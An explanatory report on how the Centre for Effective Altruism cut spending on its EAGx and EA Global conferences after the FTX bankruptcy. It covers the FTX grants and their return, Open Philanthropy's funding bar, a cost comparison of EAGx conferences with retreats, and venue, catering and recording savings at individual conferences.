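# EAGx conferences after the FTX collapse: what was cut from 2023, and what it changed

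## What is EAGx, and who paid for it before FTX collapsed?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They work on causes including malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

EAGx conferences are regional gatherings of the effective altruism movement. Local teams organise them with money and support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes the movement worldwide. CEA itself runs a larger international series, EA Global (EAG), in cities such as London, Boston and San Francisco. Both series grew quickly in 2022, but that November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that FTX's founder had pledged to give away his whole fortune, once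 estimated at $22 billion or more. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, CEA was warning people to expect cheaper conferences.

### How EAGx differs from EA Global

CEA decides who may attend EA Global, while the local team reviews applications for an EAGx. In December 2022, a member of CEA's events team described EAGx conferences as "community hosted", with CEA in a supporting role. Anyone CEA accepted for one EA Global in 2022 could attend the others that year, but acceptance to an EAGx covered only that conference. Most people at an EAGx come from the surrounding region, so they tend to travel less far.

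EA Global needs a venue that holds at least 1,500 people, while an EAGx conference usually draws a few hundred. CEA (2023) put the usual cost of an in-person EAGx at $150,000 to $500,000, or $300 to $900 per person, with events like EAGxWarsaw near the bottom of the range and EAGxNYC near the top. EAGxPrague had about 400 attendees, and one of its organisers put the cost at roughly £270 per person, including £120 for food. That was cheap even for an EAGx, partly because the venue had no in-house caterer and the team could buy whatever food it liked. Each EA Global in 2022 and 2023 cost $2 million to $3.6 million, or about $1,500 to $2,500 per person.

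CEA pays most of these bills, and tickets cover a small part. CEA has given two reasons for the large subsidy. First, many of the people who gain most from advice and new contacts are students or between jobs, and could not afford the full price. Second, experienced attendees may get little from a conference themselves while helping many others there, so a ticket price that ignored this help would keep some of the most useful people away.

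Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, published its 2023 budget in a fundraising appeal that November. Of the $31.4 million total, $15.4 million was for events. That included $9.5 million for EA Global and just under $3 million for EAGx, which was less than a tenth of the total budget.

### How CEA measures cost and results

A travel grant is money that CEA or a local team gives to an accepted attendee towards transport and accommodation. According to West, the average grant in late 2023 was $350 for EAGx and $1,100 for EA Global.

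CEA measures results mainly by surveying attendees. A "connection" is someone the attendee met at the event and would feel comfortable asking for a favour. "Likelihood to recommend" is attendees' average rating, from 0 to 10, of how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague. In *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023) used both measures to compare conferences before and after the bankruptcy, but concluded little because venues, budgets and travel funding had changed at the same time.

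Both are some distance from CEA's goal for its conferences, which is to move people into more useful work or get them there sooner. Its events staff have acknowledged this. They have no measure of career changes per dollar, and in practice they track connections, attendance and how valuable people found the event. They also said that if they cared only about connections per dollar, they might run only online conferences, which produce around half as many connections per person but cost far less. There is some more concrete evidence from Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities. According to West, it found 13 of the 64 top-scoring candidates for its 2022 programme through EAG or EAGx. That is a good result for the two series together, but it doesn't show how many of the 13 would have applied anyway.

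Cost per attendee comes in two forms:

- gross cost per attendee = event cost ÷ attendance
- net cost per attendee = (event cost − what attendees paid) ÷ attendance

The ranges given above for EAG and EAGx are gross costs, before subtracting what attendees pay for tickets. If a place at a conference costs CEA $1,500 and the attendee pays $200 for the ticket, the net cost is $1,300. The ranges also leave out CEA's salaries, software and office space, which CEA estimates would add about 25%.

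### Spending in 2022

CEA was much smaller in 2021, when it spent $6.9 million, held one in-person EA Global and counted no EAGx events. In 2022 there were three EA Globals and nine EAGx conferences. Answering questions under West's appeal, CEA's staff said that spending in 2023 was running $4.8 million to $5.8 million below the year before. It was also running about 20% under the $31.4 million budget, so CEA must have spent roughly $30 million in 2022, more than four times the 2021 figure. The estimate is rough because 2023 had not yet ended, but it is hard to doubt that the increase was large.

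Much of the new money went on making conferences easier to attend. CEA funded people's travel to any effective altruism conference that had accepted them. For its own events, it admitted every applicant who met a fixed standard and found space for them all. With a tighter budget, it would have had to cap numbers. Conferences served breakfast, lunch and dinner, and CEA tried paying volunteers at the last two EA Globals of the year.

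EA Global San Francisco, in July 2022, cost $3.6 million and was the most expensive event CEA had run. Including overheads, which CEA leaves out of its event figures, the cost was probably closer to $4.5 million. Much of the expense came from using a large American venue. CEA knew of perhaps four places in the Bay Area that could hold a conference of that size. Most big venues require events to use their own caterers, who set a minimum spend and charge a large markup. At one Oakland hotel, dinner cost about $80 a head. Audiovisual firms charged $1,000 to rent out a laptop for a week.

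Some people who went to the San Francisco event found it extravagant, and complained about the free-flowing wine, the piles of leftover sweatshirts and the staff walking round to collect empty cups. CEA's events team replied that the contacts people made at these conferences gave a very high return on the money. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024), the head of the movement's largest funder, came closer to the critics' view, writing of the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX era. He was referring to grants to reduce catastrophic risks in general, and did not single out conferences.

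### What FTX gave, and what went back

Bankman-Fried's giving reached CEA mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* listed effective altruism among the areas it would support, alongside artificial intelligence and biological risks. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. According to Kahn, it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, including $13.9 million to CEA. That award was twice what CEA had spent in all of 2021.

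Outsiders can't tell whether any of this money paid for EAGx. The fund gave it as general support for CEA's work, intended for activities including conferences, student groups and online resources, and nobody has published a breakdown that ties a sum to a particular EAGx conference. Even if none of it went directly to EAGx, the conferences could have benefited, because general support that pays for one programme frees money for another.

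FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The people who ran the Future Fund resigned together, saying they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants.

Money that FTX had already paid out was now at risk too, because a bankruptcy estate (the body that gathers what is left for the creditors) can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed. CEA was then legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several effective altruist projects. The trustees of the British charity set aside the FTX money they still held, £3.3 million and $300,000. A year later the American charity reached a deal with the estate. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware judge to approve it.

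The sums reported since then differ because some cover one charity and others cover both. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (December 2023) puts the total at $26,786,503, which equals everything the two charities received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity's share was $22.54 million. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report on its conduct by the Charity Commission, the English regulator. The estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million of older gifts.

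CEA certainly lost the use of the FTX money. In a discussion Habryka started on the movement's online forum, a commenter who had read the court papers found that most of the American sum had been meant for CEA and Longview, another Future Fund grantee. The commenter's figures for the smaller recipients leave about $18.5 million for those two, but don't show how it was divided between them. Effective Ventures stated that every dollar of the settlement came either from FTX or from a donor who knew of this use and supported it, so the settlement took nothing from other people's gifts to CEA, and new donations were safe. Habryka guessed that the unnamed donor was Open Philanthropy, but Effective Ventures did not confirm this.

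### Open Philanthropy's share

After FTX collapsed, CEA depended on Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).) Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its available assets had already shrunk before the bankruptcy. In July 2022, four months before FTX went bankrupt, Berger and Favaloro (2022) reported in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* that those assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. Over all of 2022 they fell by roughly half, and much of the drop was due to the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024 they had recovered about half of the loss.

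Berger and Favaloro also explained how a fall like this leads a funder to reject more projects. Suppose a funder ranks every grant it could make over the next 50 years by the good each would do per dollar, then funds them from the top until the money runs out. The last grant it can afford sets the "bar" the others must clear. With less money, the bar is higher, and projects that used to clear it narrowly no longer do.

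The loss of FTX also raised the bar for funding. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and that its collapse cut expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns to such funding are logarithmic, meaning that the total good done grows with log(x), where x is the money in the field. The next dollar then does good in proportion to 1/x, so halving x doubles the good it does. Besides losing its grant, CEA therefore faced stiffer competition for the remaining money, because every dollar it asked for now had better rival uses.

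Soon after the news broke, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, meaning work aimed at the far future, which in its definition included growing the effective altruism community. It promised to honour existing commitments. The pause lasted until the end of January 2023, when Karnofsky (2023) lifted it in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. CEA was therefore planning its 2023 conferences while its main funder had not yet decided how high to set its new bar for funding.

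Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. One commenter under CEA's announcement of the cuts argued that the movement could still afford its conferences, since Open Philanthropy had enough for at least a decade of longtermist spending at current rates. Another replied that the loss of FTX funding wasn't temporary, so either the movement had been spending too little on EA Global before, or it should spend less now that so much expected money was gone. The reply seems stronger, at least if the earlier budgets had counted on the FTX money.

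In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied 80% of CEA's funding, including an $11 million general support grant that June. West hoped for a similar share in 2024, plus about $2 million from other established donors, which left a gap of $3.6 million. If nobody filled it, Open Philanthropy's share would rise to about 92%. West knew of no case in which Open Philanthropy had told CEA to stop an activity because it had too little to do with catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and CEA could not carry them out without another donor. When CEA announced in December 2022 that it would probably spend less on conferences, it cited Open Philanthropy's reduced funds and the growth of the movement, which had given funders more projects to choose from.

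## What did CEA cut, and why did it keep EAGx?

On 18 December 2022, five weeks after FTX went bankrupt, CEA warned on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it would probably spend less on conferences in the coming year. Eli Nathan, who led EA Global, wrote the post with events team colleagues Ollie Base and Amy Labenz. They attributed this to the loss of FTX's money, the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and the growing number of other projects for funders to support, though they welcomed that growth.

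The team had not yet settled what to cut. CEA named five changes, some more likely than others:

- It would probably give fewer travel grants.
- It would probably stop serving breakfast, lunch and dinner every day.
- It might go back to unpaid volunteers at EA Global.
- It might charge people with higher incomes more for tickets, while keeping free and cheap tickets for students and people on low incomes.
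- It might cap attendance at some events.

A cap would have ended CEA's rule of admitting everyone who met its standard. Nathan had given that rule as the reason EA Global kept getting larger, and it meant CEA's costs rose with the number of qualified applicants.

By February 2023 CEA had settled on some of the cuts. It was dropping some meals and most travel grants, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*. It expected each EA Global to shrink to around 1,000 people, from 1,300 to 1,500 the year before, and thought attendees might rate the events a little lower. Although CEA was spending less on each attendee, it kept the EAGx series, and the same post listed seven conferences for the rest of the year, four of them provisional.

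In August 2023, CEA published a fuller list of measures in *How much do EAGs cost (and why)?* The team was serving about three meals per conference instead of five or six, offering fewer snacks, choosing cheaper venues, recording fewer talks and bargaining harder. It hoped to keep much of the value of an EA Global at about 75% of the cost, and it also planned to raise ticket prices. Nathan's rough aim was to cut CEA's spending per attendee from $1,500 to $1,000 and raise the ticket price from $200 to about $500. The net cost per attendee would then fall from $1,300 to $500, with the higher ticket price accounting for $300 of the $800 saved.

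Nathan wrote mostly about EA Global, on which the team spent far more, but he expected similar principles to apply to EAGx. An in-person EAGx usually costs $300 to $900 per person, or roughly $375 to $1,125 with CEA's overheads included.

CEA couldn't make all these savings immediately, because it had booked the venues and much of the set-up for its first two EA Globals of 2023 before FTX collapsed. Travel grants were easier to cut quickly, because CEA had not yet promised most of them.

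### Travel grants

CEA kept travel grants but told people to plan as if they would get none, unless it had already approved their request. When a commenter asked how the change would affect people who had less money or lived far away, a member of the events team guessed that EA Global would give about 10% of what it had given in 2022. CEA gave no figure for EAGx because the conferences differed too much. Some would hardly work without travel support, while others would manage roughly as before. EA Global London, in May 2023, still spent £110,000 on travel grants, or just under 6% of its costs.

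Several people objected that CEA admitted applicants too late for them to travel cheaply. One commenter knew Australians who had applied about 90 days before an EA Global in 2022 and heard back only 30 to 40 days before it. By then flights cost more, and there was little time to get a visa or arrange leave from work. Another commenter found that flights from London to San Francisco cost £400 to £500 two months ahead and perhaps £1,500 or more at two weeks' notice. Travel grants had covered much of this extra cost, so cutting them without speeding up admissions would make the delays more expensive for attendees.

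CEA's events team broadly agreed. It was about to open a single application for all three EA Globals of 2023, so that people could book further ahead. This helped EAGx less, because local teams handle admissions there and CEA could only offer them better software. Late admissions decisions probably matter less for EAGx, since most attendees have a shorter journey.

Other commenters worried about people from poorer countries, and one suggested ending grants only for people from rich countries. A student from Turkey had hoped that six people from a university group would go to the next EAGx in Europe. Without grants, the student expected to go alone, and could afford to only because of a fellowship.

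CEA replied that it would consider whether each applicant could come without help. It also said that it received few applications from low- and middle-income countries, and that most requests for travel money came from the US, the UK and Europe. But if so few requests came from poorer countries, CEA could have kept funding them at little cost, so its reply supports the commenters' proposal more than it rebuts it.

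By November 2023 CEA wanted to restore some of the money, and West listed travel grants among the first things it would fund with extra donations. He estimated that CEA could spend another $295,000 a year on them before too much went to people who would have come anyway, or whose work a conference was less likely to affect. That would pay for about 840 more people at EAGx conferences or 270 more at EA Globals, based on average grants of $350 and $1,100 respectively.

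### Where the savings came from

Before FTX collapsed, CEA budgeted $15.4 million for events in 2023, with $2.96 million (19%) for EAGx and 61% for EA Global. CEA's total spending fell by $4.8 million to $5.8 million that year, so ending EAGx would have covered only 50% to 60% of the fall. CEA has not published what EAGx actually cost in 2023, but it later put its total spending for the year at $25.1 million.

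CEA saved mostly on what it calls passthrough costs, the money it passes on to others, such as caterers. It did this without laying off anyone on the events team. It had 37 core staff at the end of 2022 and the same number in late 2023, and staff made up only about a fifth of its spending.

Nuño, a commenter on West's appeal, thought CEA was cutting the wrong things. He compared its approach to a "Washington monument strategy", in which an agency facing cuts proposes cutting its most valued services first so that people will pay to save them. In his hypothetical example, CEA has $15 million of valuable projects and $20 million of weaker ones, and its main funder reduces its grant from $35 million to $30 million to force out some of the weaker ones. If CEA threatens to cut valuable projects instead, and the public gives $5 million to save them, all the weaker ones survive.

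Nuño didn't accuse CEA of doing this deliberately, but thought it could happen because managers find it painful to let people go. His main target was the EA Forum team, which cost roughly $2 million a year, and he advised people not to donate until CEA had shrunk. He said he would change his mind if either CEA's staff or its budget turned out to be no larger than before FTX.

Compared with 2022, CEA's staff numbers were flat and its spending was down by several million dollars. It had also postponed hiring and did not plan to replace several people who had left the Forum's team. Nuño then asked about 2021, which is the better baseline because the FTX Future Fund opened only in 2022. By that standard, CEA had clearly not cut back. Its spending had risen from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, and by its own count its headcount had risen from 24 to 34.

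CEA was much larger than in 2021, but that doesn't prove it was offering up its best projects. The travel grants do fit Nuño's description, because CEA cut most of them and then asked donors to bring some back. However, CEA was also trying to avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse while it waited for a new chief executive, who could restore travel grants much more easily than rebuild a team. The published figures fit either explanation.

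### Comparing EAGx with retreats

CEA had a more direct reason to keep EAGx. Its events team also gave grants for retreats, small residential gatherings usually of 20 to 40 people, and by mid-2023 it had evidence that retreats did less good per dollar than EAGx conferences. Ollie Base, who was in charge of both, set out to compare them in *CEA Community Events Retrospective*.

Base compared five EAGx conferences from the second half of 2022, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, with seven retreats. In February and March 2023, three to eight months after the events, he surveyed attendees and received about 500 responses. He asked how many connections they had made and how many of these were "impactful", meaning that the new contact might speed up the attendee's progress towards useful work, for instance by leading to a job.

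He also read every written answer about what attendees had gained and gave each one "impact points". Starting a project in one of the movement's causes earned 50 points, getting a job, internship or full-time grant 20, switching to one of those causes 10, meeting a future collaborator 5, and being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously 1. He lowered a score if the attendee thought the same thing might have happened without the event.

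Finally, he asked organisers what they would have done without CEA's support. From their answers, he estimated that about 16% of the value of the EAGx conferences would have existed anyway, compared with 35% for the retreats. He subtracted these shares to get the "counterfactual" value, the part that CEA's support had added.

| | EAGx | Retreats | Retreat figure ÷ EAGx figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 | |
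| Total cost, including staff and organiser time | $3.14 million | $203,000 | |
| Cost per attendee | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 |
| Connections per attendee | 7.1 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Cost per counterfactual connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 |
| Cost per counterfactual impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 |
| Cost per counterfactual impact point | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 |

Base gave 40% of the weight to connections, 20% to impactful connections and 40% to impact points. The combined ratio is (0.4 × 2.0) + (0.2 × 2.1) + (0.4 × 1.4), or about 1.8 in favour of EAGx. Retreats also cost about 1.8 times as much per attendee as an EAGx, and people reported getting about as much from one as from the other.

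Base was about 75% confident that EAGx was more cost-effective, and thought the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3. That caution seems right, because the results rely on self-reports from a minority of attendees, and Base alone scored the written answers, using a scale he had devised.

A commenter asked what would happen if the highest scores counted for less. Base capped every score at 5, which changed 18 responses and nearly closed the gap in cost per impact point, to $1,639 for EAGx and $1,724 for retreats. All 18 responses came from EAGx attendees, who had supplied about 90% of the survey responses. EAGx may produce more big successes, but even if they were equally common at both kinds of event, there would be a 15% chance (0.9^18) that none of the 18 came from a retreat. With the capped scores, the combined ratio falls only to about 1.7, because most of its weight is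 on connections.

The adjustment for what would have happened anyway matters more. When Base assumed that all the events were equally likely to happen without CEA, his ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.5. He warned other funders not to rely on the adjusted figure, since CEA's support seemed less necessary partly because they were willing to pay for retreats themselves.

Another possible problem is that Base named five conferences, all held in person, but his averages look as if they include a sixth, the online EAGxVirtual. He reported 7.8 connections per person for in-person EAGx conferences and 3.7 for the virtual one. Five conferences at 7.8 and one at 3.7 average 7.1, the figure he used for EAGx as a whole. Similarly, for impactful connections, five at 3.3 and one at 1.5 average 3.0. The attendance total also suggests a sixth conference. Spread over five, 3,568 people would mean 714 at each, while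 the organisers of EAGxBerkeley estimated that 550 to 600 people came to theirs.

EAGxVirtual cost only $50 to $80 per person, so any online attendees counted in the EAGx average would lower it. If, say, 1,000 of the 3,568 attendees were online, the in-person conferences would have cost about $1,200 per person. At 7.8 connections each, that is about $154 per connection before any counterfactual adjustment, compared with $231 for the retreats. The retreats would still cost more per connection, but 1.5 times as much instead of the 1.9 times that the published averages give.

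Perhaps the most serious objection came from James Herbert of EA Netherlands, a national group, who said CEA's retreats were extraordinarily expensive. The most expensive of his group's first three retreats cost €260 per person, not counting the group's own working time. Attendees at its retreats made 4.6 connections on average, so even at €260 per person each connection cost about €57, far below any figure in CEA's comparison for retreats or EAGx. Base agreed that the retreats he had studied were at the expensive end, partly because they were longer and some included travel grants, and that "keep retreats cheap" was another reasonable lesson. Base's study is decent evidence against the kind of retreat CEA was funding, but weak evidence against retreats in general.

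Others doubted that counting connections captured what retreats do best. One commenter had been to about five EAG or EAGx conferences, and six months after them there was almost nobody he had met there whom he would ask for a favour. He still considered nearly everyone from a retreat ten years earlier a friend. His experience may not be typical, since surveyed attendees reported about as many connections months later as at the end of the event, but the survey did not measure how strong those connections were. Base still expected retreats to work better for building close relationships in a small group, or for getting a group to agree on its goals.

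### The end of retreat grants

In July 2023 CEA announced that it was winding down its grants for retreats but would keep supporting EAGx. Its reasons included the comparison and the higher bar for funding after FTX. It also expected organisers to get money from Open Philanthropy, CEA's own groups team or the EA Infrastructure Fund (which makes grants to build the movement) instead. And it wanted to do more for events on a single cause, particularly reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

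Retreat grants also created an administrative problem. A group that applied for one often had another funder paying its general costs, so Base had to ask that funder whether a retreat was a good use of more money. He thought a grantmaker who looked at the whole organisation could judge this better.

The decision can't have saved much. The seven retreats in the study cost about $190,000 before staff and organiser time, while the EAGx conferences cost about $2.6 million. Base spent around 24 hours on the retreats and 256 on EAGx. Some of the events CEA had funded, including a meeting of African organisers in Cape Town, were the first of their kind in their region, and CEA stressed that it still thought they had been worth holding. It did not rule out funding a few small events, especially near an EAG or EAGx. In the same series of posts, it invited local teams to apply to run an EAGx in 2024.

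## How did individual conferences spend less on venues, food and recording?

A conference's cost depends largely on its venue, because most large venues also control the catering. For EA Global London in May 2023, CEA paid £532,918 for the venue and £739,680 for catering, together 65% of the £1.95 million total. Audiovisual equipment and video recording were the third-largest expense, at £170,976. CEA suggested treating venue and catering as one item, since large venues include many of their own costs in the catering bill.

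### Why venues charge so much for food

At EA Global Boston in October 2023, dinner cost $65 a head, lunch $55, a cup of tea $8 and a bag of crisps $4. CEA expected to spend $550,000 there on three meals and a few snacks and drinks. Serving breakfast, lunch and dinner throughout would have cost about $1 million.

A member of CEA's events team explained in a reply under CEA's announcement that big venues charge much more per person for food than ordinary restaurants do. Several people who commented on the cuts had assumed the opposite, because a conference buys in bulk and knows the date months ahead. He guessed that venues rely on catering for much of their income but, unlike restaurants, don't serve one meal after another. The buildings also need large staffs and often stand empty. And a venue can make its rent look low by charging more for food. Customers who choose a venue by its rent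 and learn the price of lunch later may feel it is too late to switch, so CEA asks for both prices at the start.

The events team had often seen the same venues' prices for vegan and standard menus, and the two were much the same, although one commenter suspected that the vegan menus raised food costs.

The minimum spend also limits how much a team can save by serving less. In CEA's contracts, it was about the cost of three meals, or slightly fewer if coffee and snacks counted towards it. A team could therefore save money by dropping a fourth or fifth meal, but might save nothing by dropping the third. This may be partly why CEA settled on about three meals per conference. Organisers can usually pay a fee to bring in another caterer, but CEA rarely found this worthwhile. It also briefly considered food trucks, but few large venues had an obvious place to park them. Most venues also banned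 outside food, so attendees would have had to eat outdoors even in the rain.

University buildings avoid some of these costs. In *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, Hutton and Loughhead compared the venues they had considered for conferences in Australia. Universities tended to be cheaper, and their mix of classrooms and lecture halls suited an EAGx, but they had fewer event staff and organisers had to work around the semester. Commercial conference centres cost more but were easier to book, and their staff knew what a conference needed. Hotels were very expensive and did not seem to suit an EAGx at all. EAGx teams have more choice than CEA does for EA Global, because many more buildings can hold a few hundred people than 1,500.

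### Prague and Berkeley in 2022

Some EAGx conferences, such as EAGxPrague in 2022, were already cheap before FTX collapsed. EAGxPrague spent £120 (roughly $145) per person on food, a little more than the cost of two dinners in Boston, and its team was free to serve just lunch and snacks.

EAGxBerkeley, on 2–4 December 2022, had much less freedom. Despite the name, it took place at a convention centre in Oakland, the only place the team found that met its needs. The centre had only one free weekend left that year. The contract set a minimum spend on food and drink and required the team to book 75 rooms in the attached hotel. The team paid for those rooms on Friday and Saturday nights and tried to fill them with people who needed the help, three or four to a room.

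EAGxBerkeley's caterers served five meals over the weekend, with coffee and tea but no snacks. Food drew most of the complaints. Only 34% of attendees answered the survey. They rated the food 7.2 out of 10 and gave the conference 8.5 when asked if they would recommend it. One person would have accepted much worse food in return for more meals, because mealtimes were good for conversation. In their full retrospective, the organisers regretted not thinking harder about snacks when they were cutting back, and noted that leaving each meal out for about three hours had cost nothing extra. According to the shorter account, there was spare food in the volunteers' room that attendees didn't know about.

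This probably wasn't an early effect of the FTX bankruptcy, which came three weeks before the conference, because the team had already started planning the menu in October and blamed the high costs on the venue's catering minimum. In hindsight, one organiser would have considered a smaller, cheaper conference in a University of California building, though it would have been a very different event.

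The team saved far more on recording. The venue quoted $20,000 for equipment and labour to film in one room, which would have meant $60,000 for all the rooms. The organisers did it themselves for under $650. One organiser sometimes had to set up the equipment himself, and a speaker complained that recording started late. The organiser thought that paying one or two people who knew the equipment would have prevented these problems. Two technicians for three days would have cost only $6,000 at CEA's usual rate of $1,000 a day each.

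### New York in August 2023

EAGxNYC was among the first conferences CEA approved after its funding fell. The team had no firm budget until less than four months before the event, when most venues had few dates left. Over two and a half months, it found more than 150 possible venues, contacted over 40, visited at least 12 and negotiated with four. It nearly signed with one, then learned that another conference likely to attract some of the same speakers and attendees was scheduled for the same date.

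The team eventually chose a conference centre near Manhattan's Financial District. Some attendees thought it looked luxurious, but according to the short account of EAGxNYC, it cost less per attendee than any other available venue. The conference still cost about $500,000 for some 510 registered people, or roughly $980 each, which is slightly above CEA's usual range for EAGx.

This venue charged per person for the space as well as the food, while most venues charge per person only for food, so every change in the guest list altered the bill. About 24% of applications arrived in the last four days of the application window, and the headcount changed by more than 5% in the final two days before the conference. The team guessed high because the venue could not have guaranteed enough food if the estimate had been too low. When it became clear that the team was paying for people who would not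 come, it admitted some late applicants.

With the venue settled, the team had to save on everything else. It favoured local applicants, partly to spend less on travel grants. This worked only partly, because many New Yorkers applied late, after the team had waitlisted qualified people from elsewhere. Between a third and a half of the attendees were local.

The lead organiser spent about 50 hours looking for savings and found at least $5,000. For example, buying extra furniture cost less than renting it, and EA Global Boston could use it afterwards. At $38 an hour, his time was worth $1,900, less than half of what he saved. But the search also took him away from other work, and many of the options he looked into didn't save money.

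It was easier to save on recording. Most talks from earlier EAGx conferences had fewer than 100 views on CEA's YouTube channel, and professional firms quoted very high prices. At EAGxNYC, volunteers therefore recorded a talk only if the speaker asked, which saved more than $5,000. In their long retrospective, the organisers reported a few complaints from people who had wanted to watch a particular talk, but doubted that the decision had affected more than a handful of people.

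Attendees reported 10.9 connections each, the most at any American EAGx up to then, and rated the conference 8.94 out of 10. The organisers had introduced likely mentors to people they might help, and thought this was among the best uses of their time. These introductions may have helped offset what the budget left out, but the survey results don't separate their effect from the attraction of New York.

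### Melbourne, and the price of a connection

A month later, EAGxAustralia took place at the University of Melbourne, with 279 attendees. They made 7.31 connections each on average and rated the conference 8.63 out of 10. The direct cost was about A$160,000, which rose to A$200,000 after adding travel grants and subtracting ticket sales. The organisers calculated that each connection cost US$63, and compared this with the $152 average CEA had calculated for EAGx conferences in 2022.

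On those figures a connection in Melbourne cost 59% less. But the two were worked out differently. The $152, from CEA's comparison of EAGx with retreats, includes staff and organiser time and is adjusted for what would have happened anyway:

- CEA's 2022 figure: $3.14 million ÷ 20,667 connections ≈ $152
- all 2022 connections, before the 16% discount: 20,667 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 24,600
- direct costs only, with no discount: $2.6 million ÷ 24,600 ≈ $106

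The Melbourne figure does not discount connections, so $106 is the fairer comparison. EAGxAustralia cost about 40% less than that per connection, which is still a good result. On the same rough basis, EAGxNYC cost about $93 per connection ($500,000 ÷ 5,400), slightly less than the 2022 average despite its expensive Manhattan venue.

Melbourne's figures can also be converted to match CEA's method. According to Hutton and Loughhead, 23 people spent 2,440 hours organising the conference. If none of that time is already in the A$200,000, valuing it at the $38 an hour used in New York adds about US$93,000. The total is then roughly $221,000 for about 2,040 connections. Subtracting the same 16% from the connections gives $129 each, not far below the 2022 average of $152. A lower hourly rate would widen the gap. So would removing the online EAGxVirtual from the 2022 average, which it seems to have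 pulled down. Melbourne clearly spent little cash, partly because a large committee put in a great deal of time.

Later conferences in the region took fewer organiser hours but cost more per attendee. In 2024 a team of four spent about 1,450 hours on the conference in Sydney, and in 2025 a team of six spent about 1,580. Excluding travel grants, the cost per attendee rose from A$577 in 2023 to A$655 in 2024 and A$683 in 2025. The organisers could reclaim sales tax in 2024 and 2025, which lowered those two figures, so the underlying rise was larger. The 2025 team used a commercial conference venue and was very happy with it.

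More expensive venues did not always have better food. Attendees rated the food 7.75 in Melbourne, 7.31 in Sydney and 8.41 in 2025. Hutton and Loughhead attribute the 2025 score to talking to the caterer early and to luck in getting a responsive one.

### Bargaining and shared equipment in 2024

Teams that want a commercial venue can still negotiate the price. For EAGxNordics, held at a conference centre in central Copenhagen in April 2024, the organisers negotiated 45% off the final venue contract, saving about $93,000. That implies the price fell from around $207,000 to about $114,000. The saving was more than 18 times the saving EAGxNYC's lead organiser found in 50 hours of searching. Few teams can expect a discount this large, but it suggests that organisers with limited time should work on the venue contract first.

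EAGxNordics also limited its travel grants to people who could not otherwise attend. It charged students and people looking for work £49 and offered a "benefactor/cost-covering" ticket for £229.

Conferences also saved money by reusing equipment instead of renting it each time. By 2024 EAGx teams shared a basic video recording kit, which each team shipped to the next conference. This kept the low cost of EAGxBerkeley's home-made system without requiring every new team to devise its own. The organisers in Australia borrowed computers to show slides at their 2024 conference, but this went badly. In 2025 they bought three Chromebooks for about the price of renting computers for a weekend, and expected to use them for several years.

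Some teams spent less than they had planned. The organisers of EAGxAustralasia 2024, supported by CEA, had spent about A$128,500 of a planned A$223,700 by early December, two weeks after the conference. They had aimed for 300 attendees and got 259, which explains some of the underspending but far from all of it.

### Were catered dinners worth the money?

The most detailed objection to the cuts came from a commenter on CEA's announcement, who defended catered dinners. He guessed that a dinner added as much value as 20 more minutes of conference, because people would otherwise waste time looking for food and mix with fewer attendees. At $30 a head, dinner therefore cost the equivalent of $90 per hour of conference. That was less than his estimates for an EA Global itself, which he first put at $200 an hour per person ($4,000 for about 20 useful hours), then at about $100 an hour after remembering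 that the total was closer to $2,000.

The $30 figure was the weak point, because another commenter reported that conference venues typically charged $50 to $80 per meal. At those prices, the 20 minutes would cost $150 to $240 an hour. The case is weaker for an EAGx. At $300 to $900 per person, 20 useful hours cost $15 to $45 each, so even a $30 dinner, at $90 an hour, would be poor value by this test.

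The test is a little too strict on dinners, though. If an hour at a conference is worth much more than it costs, a dinner can cost more than the average hour and still be worthwhile. Whether CEA should pay for it then depends on what else the money could buy. One reply pointed out that a funder has to cancel even good things when money is short enough.

The guess of 20 minutes may also have been too low. When CEA dropped the Saturday and Sunday dinners at EA Global Bay Area in early 2023, most people left at about 6pm and did not return. When CEA served dinner, many stayed until the building closed at 10pm. If dinner gave the average person one more useful hour, an $80 meal would cost $80 per extra hour, and the commenter would have been right about EA Global despite getting the price wrong.

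But losing the evenings doesn't seem to have reduced connections much. CEA found that attendees in the Bay Area, where there was no dinner, reported about as many connections and booked about as many meetings as attendees at conferences with dinner. The events team thought the conference was a bit worse without it, but still considered the saving worthwhile. CEA was comparing one conference with others that had different attendees, so a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed, but this is still better evidence than a guess about minutes. One likely explanation is that people kept meeting in restaurants. Even in 2022, when CEA provided dinner, groups from EA Global London and EAGxOxford went out for dinners organised around a cause or profession.

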